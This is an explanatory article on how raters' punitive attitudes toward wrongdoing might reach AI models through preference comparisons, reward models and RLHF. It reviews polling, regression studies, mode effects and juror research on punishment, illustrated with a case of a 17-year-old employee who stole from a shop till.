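# How raters' punitive attitudes shape AI judgments about wrongdoing and responsibility

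## What are punitive attitudes, and how could a rater's attitude reach an AI model?

Punitive attitudes are people's views about how harshly to respond to wrongdoing. Criminologists have studied them for more than thirty years, partly because public demand for tougher sentences can shape what governments do. These attitudes may now matter for artificial intelligence too. Companies train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly on the choices of raters, people who compare two answers and pick the better one. Some of the questions people ask chatbots are about crimes such as theft, and raters bring their own views about what a thief deserves to their work.

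Suppose a shop manager asks a chatbot what to do about a 17-year-old employee who stole 400 dollars from the till, and the model drafts two answers. Answer A advises the manager to dismiss the employee and report her to the police. Answer B advises repayment, a warning and a supervised return to work. Two raters could agree on every fact of the case and still choose differently. If most raters lean one way, the finished chatbot might too, and the next manager who asks would get harsher or milder advice without knowing where it came from. That outcome is uncertain, because there are several points at which a rater's opinion can fail to influence the chatbot's advice. It also isn't obvious which lean would be a mistake, since sensible people defend each answer.

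### One theft, four judgments

People tend to treat four judgments as one when they talk about a case like this: that the act was wrong, that the employee is to blame, that she is responsible, and that somebody should punish her. If the details were slightly different, some of these judgments would hold without the others.

Wrongness is a judgment about the act. In *Moral Judgments*, a review of the psychology, Malle (2021) argues that people call something morally wrong when they see an intentional act that breaks a moral norm, and usually only when they see no good reason for it. In one experiment from the review (Linke, 2012), participants judged the theft of clothing worth 1,000 dollars by their own mother, a classmate or a foreigner. How bad they called the theft depended on how close they were to the thief, but how morally wrong they called it did not. Similarly, a manager who is fond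 of the employee may well consider taking the 400 dollars less bad but just as wrong.

Blame is a judgment of the person, and it takes more into account. According to Malle, people ask whether the employee caused the harm and whether she meant to. If she meant to, they consider her reasons. If not, they ask whether she could and should have prevented it. If she took the money because an older brother threatened her, the manager can still call the theft wrong but blame her much less for it. If she instead left the till unlocked and a customer emptied it, she did nothing wrong intentionally, but the manager may still blame her a good deal because locking the till was her job.

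Responsibility is the most ambiguous of the four. The word can mean that someone caused a thing, had a duty, is capable of moral decisions, or deserves blame, and Malle reports that moral psychologists have almost entirely stopped using it for that reason. In the shop example, the useful meaning is answerability. The employee did it and could have done otherwise, so the manager can fairly ask her to account for it and put it right, without blaming her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001, revised March 2026) describes Lacey and Pickard's proposal that the state should hold offenders responsible in this sense without blaming them. They worry that angry blame condemns the whole person and has contributed to excessive sentencing. Defenders of blame reply that proportionate anger shows victims that others take the wrong seriously.

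Punishment, finally, is something people do or recommend doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes legal punishment as a burden that someone who claims authority imposes on a supposed offender for a supposed crime, intending both to burden and to condemn. This definition fits the shop only loosely, because an employer is not a court, but it makes the two answers harder to classify than they look. Dismissal is a punishment if the manager means it as a condemnation, and closer to a precaution if the manager just wants the employee away from the till. Repayment returns money that was never hers. On one theory, it settles her material debt but leaves a moral debt that only punishment can settle. The warning in Answer B condemns her, so B is still a sanction, though a milder one.

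Two people can blame the employee equally and still disagree about what should happen to her. Malle cites evidence that people's recommendations for punishment depend on their judgments of blame, but the connection is loose. In experiments with money games, participants who could either punish an unfair player or compensate the victim preferred to compensate, and participants who could send a note of disapproval took less money from the offender. Malle doubts that games with such low stakes model real punishment well, and that seems right. The games still suggest that people's choices depend on the options they have, and a rater can often choose only between two answers that the model produced.

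### Punitiveness, and what punishment is for

Punitiveness is a person's tendency to favour harsher responses to wrongdoing, though researchers have not agreed on a definition. Trajtenberg, Ezquerra and Williams (2024), in *'Lock them up and throw away the key'*, point out that many studies never define the term, and that the others use it to mean a sentiment, a desire or support for some policy. Researchers measure punitiveness by asking people to choose a sentence for a described case, or with survey questions, which also vary. Some questions are about the death penalty, some about how unpleasant prisons should be, and some about whether courts should try juveniles as adults.

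Part of the trouble is that people who favour punishment favour it for different reasons. Five aims come up again and again, in philosophy and in the surveys:

- Retribution gives the offender what she deserves, in proportion to what she did.
- Deterrence discourages her from doing it again, or discourages other people from trying. The rest of the shop's staff will hear what happened.
- Incapacitation takes away the opportunity. Prison does this in the criminal law, and dismissal does it in the shop, at least for this till.
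- Rehabilitation changes the offender, through treatment, training or support, so that she can go back to ordinary life. The supervised return in Answer B has this aim.
- Restoration repairs the damage between the offender and the person she wronged. Repayment is the obvious means, usually with an apology.

A person's aim in punishing does not always show how severe a punishment she wants, even though retribution, deterrence and incapacitation sound harsher than the other two aims. Some researchers measure punitiveness partly by people's aims, counting support for retribution or hostility to rehabilitation towards the score. Others, as Trajtenberg and colleagues note, treat aims and severity as separate matters. The shop case is a reason to keep them separate. Someone who cares about desert may object to Answer A because a first theft of 400 dollars does not deserve a police record; many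 philosophers use retribution only to set an upper limit on punishment. Someone who cares about reforming the employee may pick A, believing that a visit from the police will teach her what a warning would not. Many people also hold several aims at once, and want offenders both punished and helped.

If a rater picks Answer A, we know that she preferred it to the other answer, but not why. She may have wanted the employee to suffer, wanted to protect the shop, or simply thought that a manager should involve the police when there has been a crime.

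### From a rater's choice to a model's advice

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned only to predict text. It may contain the right answer to a question but still respond in a way that isn't much use to the person asking. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large base model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. A comparable model with further training answered in two sentences.

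The classic form of this further training goes back to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI built before ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company hired 40 contractors, chosen through a screening test, to supply the human judgments. The contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the developers trained the base model to imitate them. Training on raters' preferences came after that.

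The partly trained model produces two or more answers to the same question, such as A and B in the shop manager example, and a rater marks the better one. This kind of label is called a preference comparison. Lambert stresses that the judgment is relative, so the chosen answer need not be correct, or even good, as long as the rater thinks it is better than the other. On many rating screens, raters also record how much better it is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced the result to a plain win or loss before training on it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as a known weakness that paired choices can hide how strong a preference is, so a rater who finds A slightly more sensible leaves the same record as one who finds B outrageous.

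Developers then train a second model, the reward model, on thousands of these labels to predict which answer a rater would prefer. It gives each answer a single score, which is higher for answers that raters would probably like. The usual formula for turning choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. The InstructGPT team used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts (the texts that users send to the model). If raters tend to choose answers that recommend dismissal and reporting, those answers will tend to score well.

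In the last step, the language model answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the language model from changing too much. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. For InstructGPT, the final step used about 31,000 prompts without human labels, so the reward model's scores took the place of raters' judgments on questions the raters had not seen. If the reward model has learned from theft cases to score harsh answers higher, this step could spread that harshness to advice about a student who plagiarised or a tenant who broke a window.

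Developers usually repeat these steps, collecting new comparisons on the improved model and training it again. Some use direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Raters' choices influence the model under either method.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fitted the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values in some broader sense. They also checked whether this group had unusual preferences. Raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the raters who had. This is some evidence that the choice of raters matters less than one might fear. But nearly half of the prompts asked the model to generate text, such as a short story, and a rater's views on crime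 have little to do with whether she likes a story. The team said that the harder test, prompts on which people disagree about the right behaviour, still needed work.

Raters can disagree because of carelessness or because their outlooks differ. One rater may pick Answer A because it is late and she has only skimmed Answer B, while another picks it because she nearly always favours dismissal for theft. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview of the method, allows for both when it describes the preferences behind a reward model as noisy and potentially heterogeneous. Careless errors should roughly cancel out over many labels, but a settled difference in outlook will not unless the rater pool happens to contain an equal and opposite one. Lambert lists two open questions for the field: whether disagreement is noise or a signal, and whether professional raters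 follow their instructions or their own values. The second may matter more for punitive attitudes, because a rater who faithfully applies a rulebook adds very little of her own attitude to the labels.

Raters are also not the only influence on a model. Developers train models to follow written descriptions of how they should behave. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 states that the later stages of training aimed at the values in a written constitution, though it still lists "preference selection" among the jobs of paid workers. Anthropic's model reports (2026) for its autumn releases add that the training data included text from other models. Models now do much of the rating too. A developer can show a model two answers and a written principle and ask which answer fits the principle better. Developers do this partly because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that one human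 comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that one from a leading model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while model labels are more consistent but more biased. A model judge that slightly favours dismissal would presumably do so in case after case. It might also have learned that preference from the human raters behind its own training, in which case their attitudes would reach the new model indirectly. Developers of the latest models have not disclosed how they balance human and machine ratings.

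### The four links

Four things have to be true for a rater's punitiveness to reach the shop manager. Researchers have mostly studied them separately, and evidence for one doesn't show that the next is true.

1. People differ. Raters who see the same theft must want noticeably different responses to it. If nearly everyone would choose Answer B, there is no difference to pass on.
2. Their labels differ. The disagreement has to survive the rating task. Raters may follow the developer's instructions instead of their own views, or choose the answer that is longer or better laid out.
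3. Training passes the difference on. The reward model has to pick up the pattern from labels that contain a great deal else, and RLHF has to move the language model in that direction, even where a written constitution pulls the other way.
4. The deployed model's advice shows it. A manager who types the question into the finished chatbot must get a different answer from the one she would have got if other people had done the rating.

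## How much do people differ in how harshly they would punish?

People differ a great deal in how harshly they would punish, at least in the United States, where pollsters have asked about it for decades. National polls tend to ask about more serious matters than 400 dollars missing from a till, such as whether the state should execute murderers, whether courts go easy on criminals, and whether a violent 15-year-old belongs in an adult court. The answers are only a rough guide to what someone would tell the shop manager, but they give a sense of how far apart people are and who tends to favor harsher punishment.

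### The death penalty

In July 2026, Pew Research Center polled 3,554 US adults on whether they strongly or somewhat favoured or opposed "the death penalty for persons convicted of murder". *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (Oliphant and Cerda, 2026) reports that 66% favoured it and 32% opposed it. Support was 84% among Republicans and people who lean Republican, compared with 51% on the Democratic side. Republicans were also more likely to be strongly in favour (47%, compared with 15% of Democrats).

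Democrats disagree among themselves much more than Republicans do. Only 38% of liberal Democrats favour the death penalty, but 62% of conservative and moderate Democrats do. Among Republicans the same split is 81% for moderates and liberals and 87% for conservatives. Education follows a similar pattern, as these percentages in favour from Oliphant and Cerda show:

| Education | Everyone | Democrats and leaners | Republicans and leaners |
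|---|---|---|---|
| Postgraduate degree | 52 | 36 | 81 |
| College degree | 62 | 44 | 84 |
| Some college | 69 | 56 | 84 |
| High school or less | 71 | 60 | 87 |

Education makes a 24-point difference in support among Democrats but barely any among Republicans. The gap among Democrats matters to any company that hires its raters mostly from people with advanced degrees. Support also varies by race, with 70% of White adults, 65% of Asian adults, 62% of Hispanic adults and 49% of Black adults in favour. It varies less by age, at 59% among people under 30 and between 66% and 70% in the older groups.

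The parties differ by 33 points on the death penalty, but party accounts for only about 12% of the variation in people's for-or-against answers, as calculated from Pew's figures. The rest is disagreement among people on the same side. Education accounts for 4% at most. Two randomly chosen Democrats would disagree about the death penalty half the time, about as often as a Democrat and a Republican would. Two Republicans would disagree about a quarter of the time.

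So party would be a poor guide to an individual rater's answer but a good guide to the average answer of a large group. When a Democrat and a Republican disagree, the Republican is the one in favour about five times in six.

Some of the disagreement is about facts. Pew Research Center's *Views of administration of capital punishment by age, education, and race* (2026) reports that, among the same respondents, 90% of those who favour the death penalty call it morally justified for a crime like murder, but only half think it deters serious crime. For many supporters, then, it seems to be enough that the offender deserves it. Of those who oppose the death penalty, 26% also call it morally justified. They presumably object to something else, such as the risk of executing an innocent person or unfairness in who receives the sentence.

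Black adults are much more likely than White adults (85% against 40%) to think that Black people are more likely than White people to be sentenced to death for similar crimes. A Black respondent who opposes the death penalty may therefore want to punish murder just as harshly as a White respondent who supports it. Perceived unfairness can't fully explain the difference in support, though, because Black adults are also less likely than White adults to call the death penalty morally justified (55% against 73%).

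A Gallup poll three months later found much lower support. Jones (2026), in *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level*, reports that 49% of Americans favoured the death penalty, the first reading below half since 1971 in a series Gallup began in 1936. Miller (2026), in *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution*, adds that Gallup questioned 1,200 adults, starting the day after a prisoner in Tennessee survived an execution attempt. That news may have lowered support somewhat, but people also voice less support by telephone, which Gallup used, than online. The party gap remained, with 73% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats in favour.

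### Courts and young offenders

The General Social Survey's *courts* question comes closer to everyday crime. Interviewers for this long-running national survey ask whether courts in the respondent's area deal "too harshly or not harshly enough with criminals". In 1972, 66% said not harshly enough. The figure reached 85% in 1994, then fell to 68% in 2000, 53% in 2018 and 52% in 2022. Americans became more divided on the question between 1994 and 2022, as the share who said too harshly rose from 3% to 17%.

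These percentages come from raw counts, which aren't weighted to make the sample resemble the population, and they include people who said they didn't know. Neither seems to distort the trend. *Twenty-First Century Punitiveness* (Brown and Socia, 2016) gives weighted figures of 75% for 2000 and 63% for 2014, and the raw counts match them almost exactly when the don't-knows are excluded. Without the don't-knows, the percentage has fallen from 89% to 61% since 1994.

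The direction of the change is more certain than the exact level. In an experiment by Applegate and Sanborn (2011), fewer people called for harshness when the question was worded in other ways. In 2022 the General Social Survey also used a second version, *courtsnv*, which recorded "about right" only when telephone respondents volunteered it. With that option mostly gone, 68% said "not harshly enough." That is still well below the 1994 figure, and the share giving this answer to the standard version had already fallen to 53% before the survey began to move away from face-to-face interviews. The General Social Survey's *Quick Guide to Variables in the 2024 GSS Cross-section (Release 3a)* lists the courts questions for 2024 as well, but the survey's tables of counts for them stop at 2022.

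Opinion can also swing quickly. Gallup's *Americans More Critical of U.S. Criminal Justice System* reports that 58% of Americans said in October 2023 that the system was not tough enough on crime, up from 41% in 2020, the lowest figure on record. In polls between 1992 and 2003, the share ranged from 65% to 83%. The 2023 poll showed the usual divisions by party and race, with 75% of Republicans, 42% of Democrats, 63% of White adults and 49% of people of colour wanting a tougher system. If raters' attitudes do influence a model, the year a company collected its ratings might matter as well as the people it hired.

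The public has become more lenient toward young offenders, and the parties have moved apart on this issue. Gallup asks whether the justice system should treat 14- to 17-year-olds who commit violent crimes as adults or more leniently in a juvenile court. In 2000, 65% said as adults. By October 2025, 41% said as adults and 50% preferred leniency, according to Gallup's *Americans Prefer Tempered Crime-Fighting Methods* (2025). Republican support for treating them as adults has stayed between 59% and 67%, while support has fallen by at least half among independents and among Democrats, to 27% in the latter group. An earlier Gallup report, *Americans Divided on Treatment of Violent Juvenile Offenders*, also notes major divides by age and education.

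The 17-year-old at the till is in the same age group, but she didn't hurt anyone. A respondent who would send a violent teenager to an adult court might well let her off with a warning.

### Who tends to be harsher

Researchers usually use regression to study why some people are harsher than others. This statistical method estimates how strongly two traits go together among people who are alike in the other respects measured. Suppose religious people are harsher than others, but also older. Regression in effect compares religious and non-religious people of the same age to see whether they still differ in harshness.

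Brown and Socia applied it to the General Social Survey's answers from 2000 and 2014. They wanted to test several explanations of punitiveness against each other, so they built a scale for each out of the survey's questions:

- Racial resentment, from five questions about help for Black Americans. One asks whether they should overcome prejudice as other minorities did, "without special favors".
- Animus toward the poor, from questions about welfare, aid to the poor and whether government should reduce differences in income.
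- Social anxiety, from three questions about whether most people are trustworthy, helpful and fair.

They also took account of concern about crime, distrust of the courts, racial stereotypes, political outlook, religiosity, authoritarian views on raising children, age, race, sex, education and place of residence.

In both years, all three scales predicted support for the death penalty, even after controlling for the other variables in the model. In 2014, a person one unit higher on animus toward the poor had 1.93 times the odds of supporting the death penalty. One unit is a large difference, roughly a standard deviation on every question in the scale. From a baseline of 65% support, the national figure that year, one more unit of animus would correspond to about 78% support. One more unit of racial resentment would correspond to about 74%, and one more unit of social anxiety to about 72%.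 In 2014 the three scales also predicted the view that courts are not harsh enough, though a little more weakly.

The names of these scales suggest more hostility than their questions measure. Someone can oppose welfare spending on economic grounds, without any hostility to poor people, and still score high on animus toward the poor. Brown and Socia controlled for how conservative people said they were, but a single seven-point question can't capture everything about a person's politics. It is safer to say that people who oppose government help for poor and Black Americans tend to be more punitive, without concluding that prejudice is the cause.

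There is only weak evidence that people who have suffered from crime are harsher. Kleck and Jackson (2017), in *Does crime cause punitiveness?*, analysed a national survey on prison sentences for four crimes and on the death penalty. People were no more punitive if they lived in high-crime areas, had been victims, knew victims, thought they were at risk or feared crime. They were more punitive if they often watched local television news or lived in a more Republican county, and punitiveness also varied by race.

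Brown and Socia did find that people concerned about crime were more likely to want harsher courts. But they counted anyone as concerned who thought the country spent too little on law enforcement or on halting rising crime. That opinion, unlike having been burgled, is already close to asking for toughness. Together, the two studies suggest that people's ideas about crime matter more than their experience of it.

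Moral values also matter, and they complicate the idea that some people are harsh in general. In *Moral Foundations, Intuitions of Justice, and the Intricacies of Punitive Sentiment*, Silver (2017) surveyed 915 American adults through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Such people are probably more like raters than the general public is. Respondents chose a punishment for each of nine offences, from nothing to life in prison. They also gave their views on policies such as mandatory minimum sentences and answered questions about five moral concerns: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

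People with different moral concerns were harsher about different crimes. Those who cared more about harm chose heavier punishments for crimes against individuals, such as stealing an elderly woman's purse. Those who cared more about loyalty and authority punished crimes against the group more harshly, such as putting government secrets on the internet. Those who cared more about purity were harsher about offences such as smoking crack cocaine. Silver also tested whether a single underlying harshness could explain all nine answers. That explanation fitted the data badly, while three separate tendencies, one for each group of offences, fitted well.

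Punitiveness is still partly general. In Silver's data, people who favoured tough policies tended to choose heavier punishments for all three groups of offences. But someone can be severe about drugs and mild about theft, so her opinion of drug laws may be a poor guide to how harshly she would punish theft.

Which sex or religious group is more punitive also depends on the question. Women in Silver's survey were harsher than men about purity offences and milder about crimes against the group, but did not differ from them on general policy. In Brown and Socia's data for 2000, men had 1.6 times women's odds of supporting the death penalty, but only about two-thirds of women's odds of wanting harsher courts. More religious people were less likely to support the death penalty once Brown and Socia controlled for other factors, but religiosity made no clear difference to opinions of the courts.

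### What the correlations leave open

All of these studies measured people's attitudes at one time and looked for traits that go together. That leaves at least three things unsettled.

Kleck and Jackson's result does not show which comes first, watching local television news or wanting harsher punishment. The news is full of crime, and watching a lot of it might make people harsher, but it is just as possible that people who already want tougher sentences enjoy crime stories more.

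Controlling for a variable can also hide a cause that works through it. Dolan (2022), in *Racial resentment plays a significant role*, describes a study in which evangelical Christians were no longer significantly more punitive once the researchers accounted for racial resentment. The regression would give the same numbers under two different explanations. Evangelicals may be more resentful for some reason other than religion, such as where they live. Or life in some churches may encourage resentment, which then encourages punitiveness, in which case religion matters a good deal.

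Brown and Socia ran into this problem with racial stereotypes, the beliefs that Black people are lazy or unintelligent. Stereotypes seemed to have no effect in the main analysis, but when the researchers looked for indirect routes, they found that people who held the stereotypes were more resentful, and that resentful people were more punitive. Silver left conservatism out of the main analysis because moral values may be part of what makes people conservative, so controlling for it could hide some of the influence of those values. Adding conservatism as a check barely changed the results.

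The last difficulty is that these studies left out traits that may matter. Neither Brown and Socia nor Silver, for example, asked whether people think offenders can change. A rater who believes the employee will steal again regardless has little reason to choose the supervised return in Answer B. If people with that belief also tend to oppose welfare, some of the apparent effect of animus toward the poor may come from pessimism about reform.

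A company could compare its raters with its users to see which group is harsher without knowing what makes people harsh. The causes would matter if the company tried to correct the difference by balancing its raters on party or education, because those traits leave most of the variation in harshness unexplained.

### Beyond the United States

Raters work in many countries, but the evidence so far is all American. A proper comparison would put the same case to people in each country. A country's laws are a weak guide to its people's attitudes. Miller quotes an Amnesty International official who says 113 countries have abolished the death penalty, but a government can abolish a punishment that many of its citizens still want.

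Silver suggests that cultural differences in the weight given to values such as purity and loyalty might help explain why some countries punish homosexuality with death or life in prison. This is a conjecture, since Silver surveyed only Americans. If it is right, countries would differ in which acts people punish harshly as well as in how harsh people are overall. A rater pool could then be stricter than the AI's users about drugs and more lenient about theft.

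The causes of punitiveness may vary too, as they do even among Americans. Baker, Cañarte and Day (2018) found in *Race, Xenophobia, and Punitiveness Among the American Public* that hostility to foreigners was strongly associated with punitiveness among White respondents, moderately among Black respondents and weakly among Hispanic respondents. A questionnaire that identifies the harshest raters in Ohio might not do so in Kenya, so a company with raters in both places would do better to ask them directly about the kinds of cases its users bring.

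### Wanting punishment and help at once

Many people want offenders both punished and helped. In Gallup's October 2023 poll, 58% of Americans said the justice system was not tough enough. Nearly two-thirds also said the better way to reduce crime was to put money into problems such as drug addiction, homelessness and mental health, while 35% preferred to strengthen law enforcement. The two majorities must overlap, so at least a fifth of respondents wanted both a tougher system and more spending on the causes of crime.

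The overlap is not mainly among Republicans. Among Democrats, 42% called the system too soft and 87% favoured dealing with social problems, so at least 29% held both views. The same calculation gives at least 15% for Republicans. These are the smallest overlaps that the totals allow, so the true figures could be much higher.

Kiefer's *Public on Justice System* described an earlier Gallup survey in which 65% said that the system was not tough enough, while the public again preferred attacking social and economic problems to improving law enforcement. The two views are consistent, since a person can think that a burglar deserves a longer sentence and also that fewer people would become burglars if more of them had treatment for addiction.

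Much spending on social problems, however, goes to people who have done nothing wrong, so it is not quite the same as rehabilitating offenders. Brown and Socia considered a measure that comes closer, the belief that the country spends too much on drug rehabilitation. They dropped it as a second measure of punitiveness because it was so weakly related to their first, wanting harsher courts. The correlation between the two was 0.02 in 2000 and 0.09 in 2014, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

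Researchers can miss that some people want both punishment and social solutions to crime if they make them choose. Unnever and Cullen, whose 2010 study Brown and Socia set out to repeat, measured punitive attitudes partly by asking whether people preferred punishment or social solutions, such as better schools. Someone who wants both has to pick one, and then looks either punitive or lenient. A rater choosing between Answer A and Answer B has the same problem. She may want the manager to report the theft and then rehire the employee under supervision, but neither answer offers that.

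## What does a person's answer about punishment measure?

An answer about punishment depends on the question as well as on the person. Someone may sound harsher on an online form than on the telephone, or say that criminal sentences are generally too soft but agree with the judge in the one case she knows well, so it is difficult to say how punitive she really is. A rater's label for an AI system is also an answer to a question, and a developer could get harsher or milder labels from the same raters by changing the question.

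### Telephone and online polls

A mode effect is a difference in survey answers that comes from how pollsters ask, for example by telephone or online. The death penalty produces a large one. While Pew Research Center was moving its polls from the telephone to an online panel, it ran three telephone polls at almost the same times as three online ones. Oliphant and Cerda give these percentages in favour of the death penalty for murder:

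| Poll | Everyone, phone | Everyone, online | Democrats, phone | Democrats, online | Republicans, phone | Republicans, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 55 | 65 | 36 | 49 | 78 | 84 |
| January 2020 | 53 | 62 | 34 | 46 | 75 | 80 |
| August 2020 | 52 | 65 | 32 | 49 | 74 | 83 |

Support was 9 to 13 points higher online than by telephone. The difference was larger among Democrats (12 to 17 points) than among Republicans (5 to 9), so the measured gap between the parties was about 42 points by telephone and about 34 online.

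Gallup gives two general reasons for mode effects: people take in a question differently when they read it than when they hear it, and an interviewer's presence can influence what they say. A Democrat who supports the death penalty may not want to admit it to a stranger, which would explain why Democrats' answers changed more. Pew's polls can't confirm this. They also reached different people, since only the online respondents belonged to a standing panel.

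It isn't obvious which method better measures what people think. People may be franker when they are alone with a screen, or they may just think less before answering.

In 2026 the two pollsters differed even more, with 66% in favour in Pew's July poll and 49% in Gallup's October poll. Pew's poll was mainly online, with some telephone interviews, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey Final Topline* (2026). Gallup almost certainly used the telephone, as it did for its October 2024 poll on crime (Gallup, 2024) and again in July 2026 (Gallup, 2026). It has decided to keep its monthly series on the telephone because its own tests showed that switching to the web could change the answers.

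The wording also differed. Pew offers four answers, while Gallup asks whether people are "in favor of the death penalty for a person convicted of murder" and records yes or no. The difference probably matters little. Jones and Saad (2019), in *October Wave 2 Final Topline*, found 56% in favour with Gallup's question in October 2019, a month after Pew's own telephone poll found 55%.

Survey mode probably accounts for more than half of the 17 points, but not all of them unless the mode effect has grown since 2020. Some of the rest may be sampling error, which is about 4 points either way for a Gallup poll of this size. The failed execution in Tennessee can't have made much difference unless support had otherwise been rising, because Miller reports that support in Gallup's poll was only three points lower than a year earlier. Gallup's polls show support falling by seven points since 2019, while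 Pew's online polls show almost no change.

Online polls are probably a better guide than interviewer-led polls to how raters would answer, because raters also work at a screen, usually with nobody listening. But raters know their employer may check their work, which could make them as careful as they would be with an interviewer.

### What else the question offers

People's answers also change when a question names an alternative. Later in October 2019, Gallup asked a new sample whether the death penalty or life imprisonment "with absolutely no possibility of parole" was the better penalty for murder. Only 36% chose the death penalty, while 56% had favoured it in the poll earlier that month. If the two samples were alike, at least a third of the people who favour the death penalty do not think it is the better choice. Jones and Saad report drops of about 20 points in both parties, from 80%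 to 58% among Republicans and from 39% to 19% among Democrats.

The two polls can differ without anyone having changed their mind, because a person can find the death penalty acceptable and still prefer another punishment. Preferring life without parole doesn't necessarily make someone lenient, since it is one of the harshest sentences there is.

A rater who would prefer repayment and a warning can also look punitive or lenient, depending on which replies she compares. If one reply tells the shop manager to dismiss the employee and the other tells him to forget about the 400 dollars, she might choose dismissal and look punitive. If the second reply had recommended repayment, she would have chosen it and looked lenient.

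### A one-line question and a full case

When a pollster asks whether courts are too soft on criminals, each respondent has to decide which criminals to think about, and many probably think of the ones on the news. Researchers in Tasmania instead asked people about a criminal they knew a good deal about.

*Public judgement on sentencing* presents the final results of the study, which surveyed 698 jurors from 138 trials between 2007 and 2009. When a jury found someone guilty, the judge invited the jurors to stay and hear the lawyers' submissions on the sentence. Each juror who took part chose a sentence before the judge announced one. By then, the jurors knew about as much as the judge did about the offence and the offender.

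Of these jurors, 52% chose a more lenient sentence than the judge and 44% a harsher one. When the researchers asked the same jurors about sentences in general, most gave the usual answer that sentences were too lenient, with 80% saying so about sex offences and 76% about violence.

The researchers then sent the jurors the judge's reasons and a booklet of facts about crime and sentencing. Of the 445 who returned a second survey, 90% called the judge's sentence very or fairly appropriate. Their general opinions softened a little, but a gap remained for every type of crime except drug offences:

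| Type of offence | Said sentences in general were too lenient (%) | Wanted a harsher sentence in their own case (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 70 | 46 |
| Violence | 66 | 35 |
| Drugs | 49 | 46 |
| Property | 46 | 28 |

The table somewhat overstates the inconsistency because its first column includes jurors from every kind of trial. Among jurors from property trials, 36% said that sentences for property crime were too lenient and 30% had chosen a harsher sentence than the judge, which is a small difference. For violence, the figures were 62% and 49%.

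Some of the gap may come from mistaken ideas about crime. Recorded crime in Tasmania had been falling for years, but only 7% of the jurors knew that. Two in five thought that more than half of all crime was violent, when the true figure was a quarter or less. The more punitive jurors were more often wrong, but as with local television news, it isn't clear whether the mistaken beliefs or the punitive attitudes come first. The booklet had a modest effect, and most jurors still said after receiving it that sentences for sex and violent offences were too lenient. Knowing one case well therefore seems to matter more than knowing the statistics.

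Information led some jurors to accept more punishment. Jurors who had first chosen a milder sentence than the judge's were readier to accept the judge's view than those who had chosen a harsher one. After receiving the judge's reasons, only 18% of the lenient jurors still wanted a milder sentence than the judge's, while 57% of the harsher jurors still wanted a harsher one.

Only 36% of the eligible jurors responded to the study's survey, and as few as 14% did in one city. The survey form listed a range of sentences to keep jurors from thinking only of prison, which may have encouraged some milder choices. The comparison also depends on the judge, because the same jurors would look more lenient next to a more severe one. Still, a later study in the state of Victoria, *Measuring jurors’ views on sentencing*, surveyed 987 jurors from 124 trials and likewise found that judges and jurors were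 much closer than opinion polls suggest.

Jurors learn about one case, while a deliberative poll gives people time to learn and argue about a whole policy. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell's *Considered Opinions* describes the first such poll, held in Manchester in April 1994 on crime. Interviewers questioned a random sample of 869 British voters and invited them to a weekend of discussion, and 301 came. They received a balanced briefing booklet, talked in small groups for more than five hours, and questioned panels of experts and politicians. At the end they filled in the same questionnaire as before.

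Before the weekend, 57% of participants thought prison was an effective way of preventing crime, compared with 38% afterwards, according to The Independent's *New-style poll reveals people's real opinions*. Support for stiffer sentences also fell. Participants became less punitive on many questions, though not all.

The drop in confidence in prison is large, but the question was about whether prison works. A person can learn that prison prevents few burglaries and still believe that burglars deserve five years in prison. The poll also had no randomly assigned control group, so some of the change may have had other causes. Because the participants read, listened and argued over the same few days, we can't tell which of these changed their minds.

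Discussion can also make people harsher. For *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000), Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman had about 3,000 people serve on mock juries that awarded punitive damages, money that a wrongdoer pays as a punishment. The juries' awards were typically higher than their members' own judgments before the discussion. So thinking harder doesn't always make people more lenient, whether or not considered views deserve more weight.

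A rater who reads the manager's message knows more about the theft than a poll respondent knows about "criminals", but far less than a juror knows about a defendant. The manager may not have mentioned that the employee was paying her mother's rent, or that she had stolen before. A company that tested its raters with general questions about crime might conclude that they were very punitive, then find that they labeled particular cases fairly mildly.

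### Ranking offences and choosing sentences

Some researchers have found that people agree closely about punishment, while others have found that they disagree wildly. Both can be right, because people can agree on which offences are worse and still disagree on how much punishment any of them deserves. Imagine two people, Ruth and Dale, who each choose a sentence for four offences:

| Offence | Ruth | Dale |
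|---|---|---|
| Shoplifting a 40-dollar shirt | A warning | 1 month in prison |
| Taking 400 dollars from an employer's till | 1 month in prison | 1 year in prison |
| Burgling an empty house | 6 months in prison | 5 years in prison |
| Robbing a cashier at knifepoint | 2 years in prison | 20 years in prison |

Ruth and Dale rank the offences identically, so they would agree on which offence deserves more punishment in each of the six possible pairs. But the prison sentences Dale chooses are at least ten times as long as Ruth's.

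The best-known evidence that people agree about punishment concerns how they rank offences. In *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice* (2007), Robinson and Kurzban asked people to rank 24 short descriptions of theft, violence and deception by how much punishment each deserved. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when people's rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. It was 0.95 in the original study and 0.88 in a larger online study. People agreed much less about other offences, such as those involving drugs.

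These figures are very high, but Kendall's W uses only the order of the offences, so Ruth and Dale would score a perfect 1. It also tends to be high when the offences differ greatly in seriousness, since almost anyone will rank murder above petty theft. Agreement would be more surprising if all 24 offences were kinds of shoplifting.

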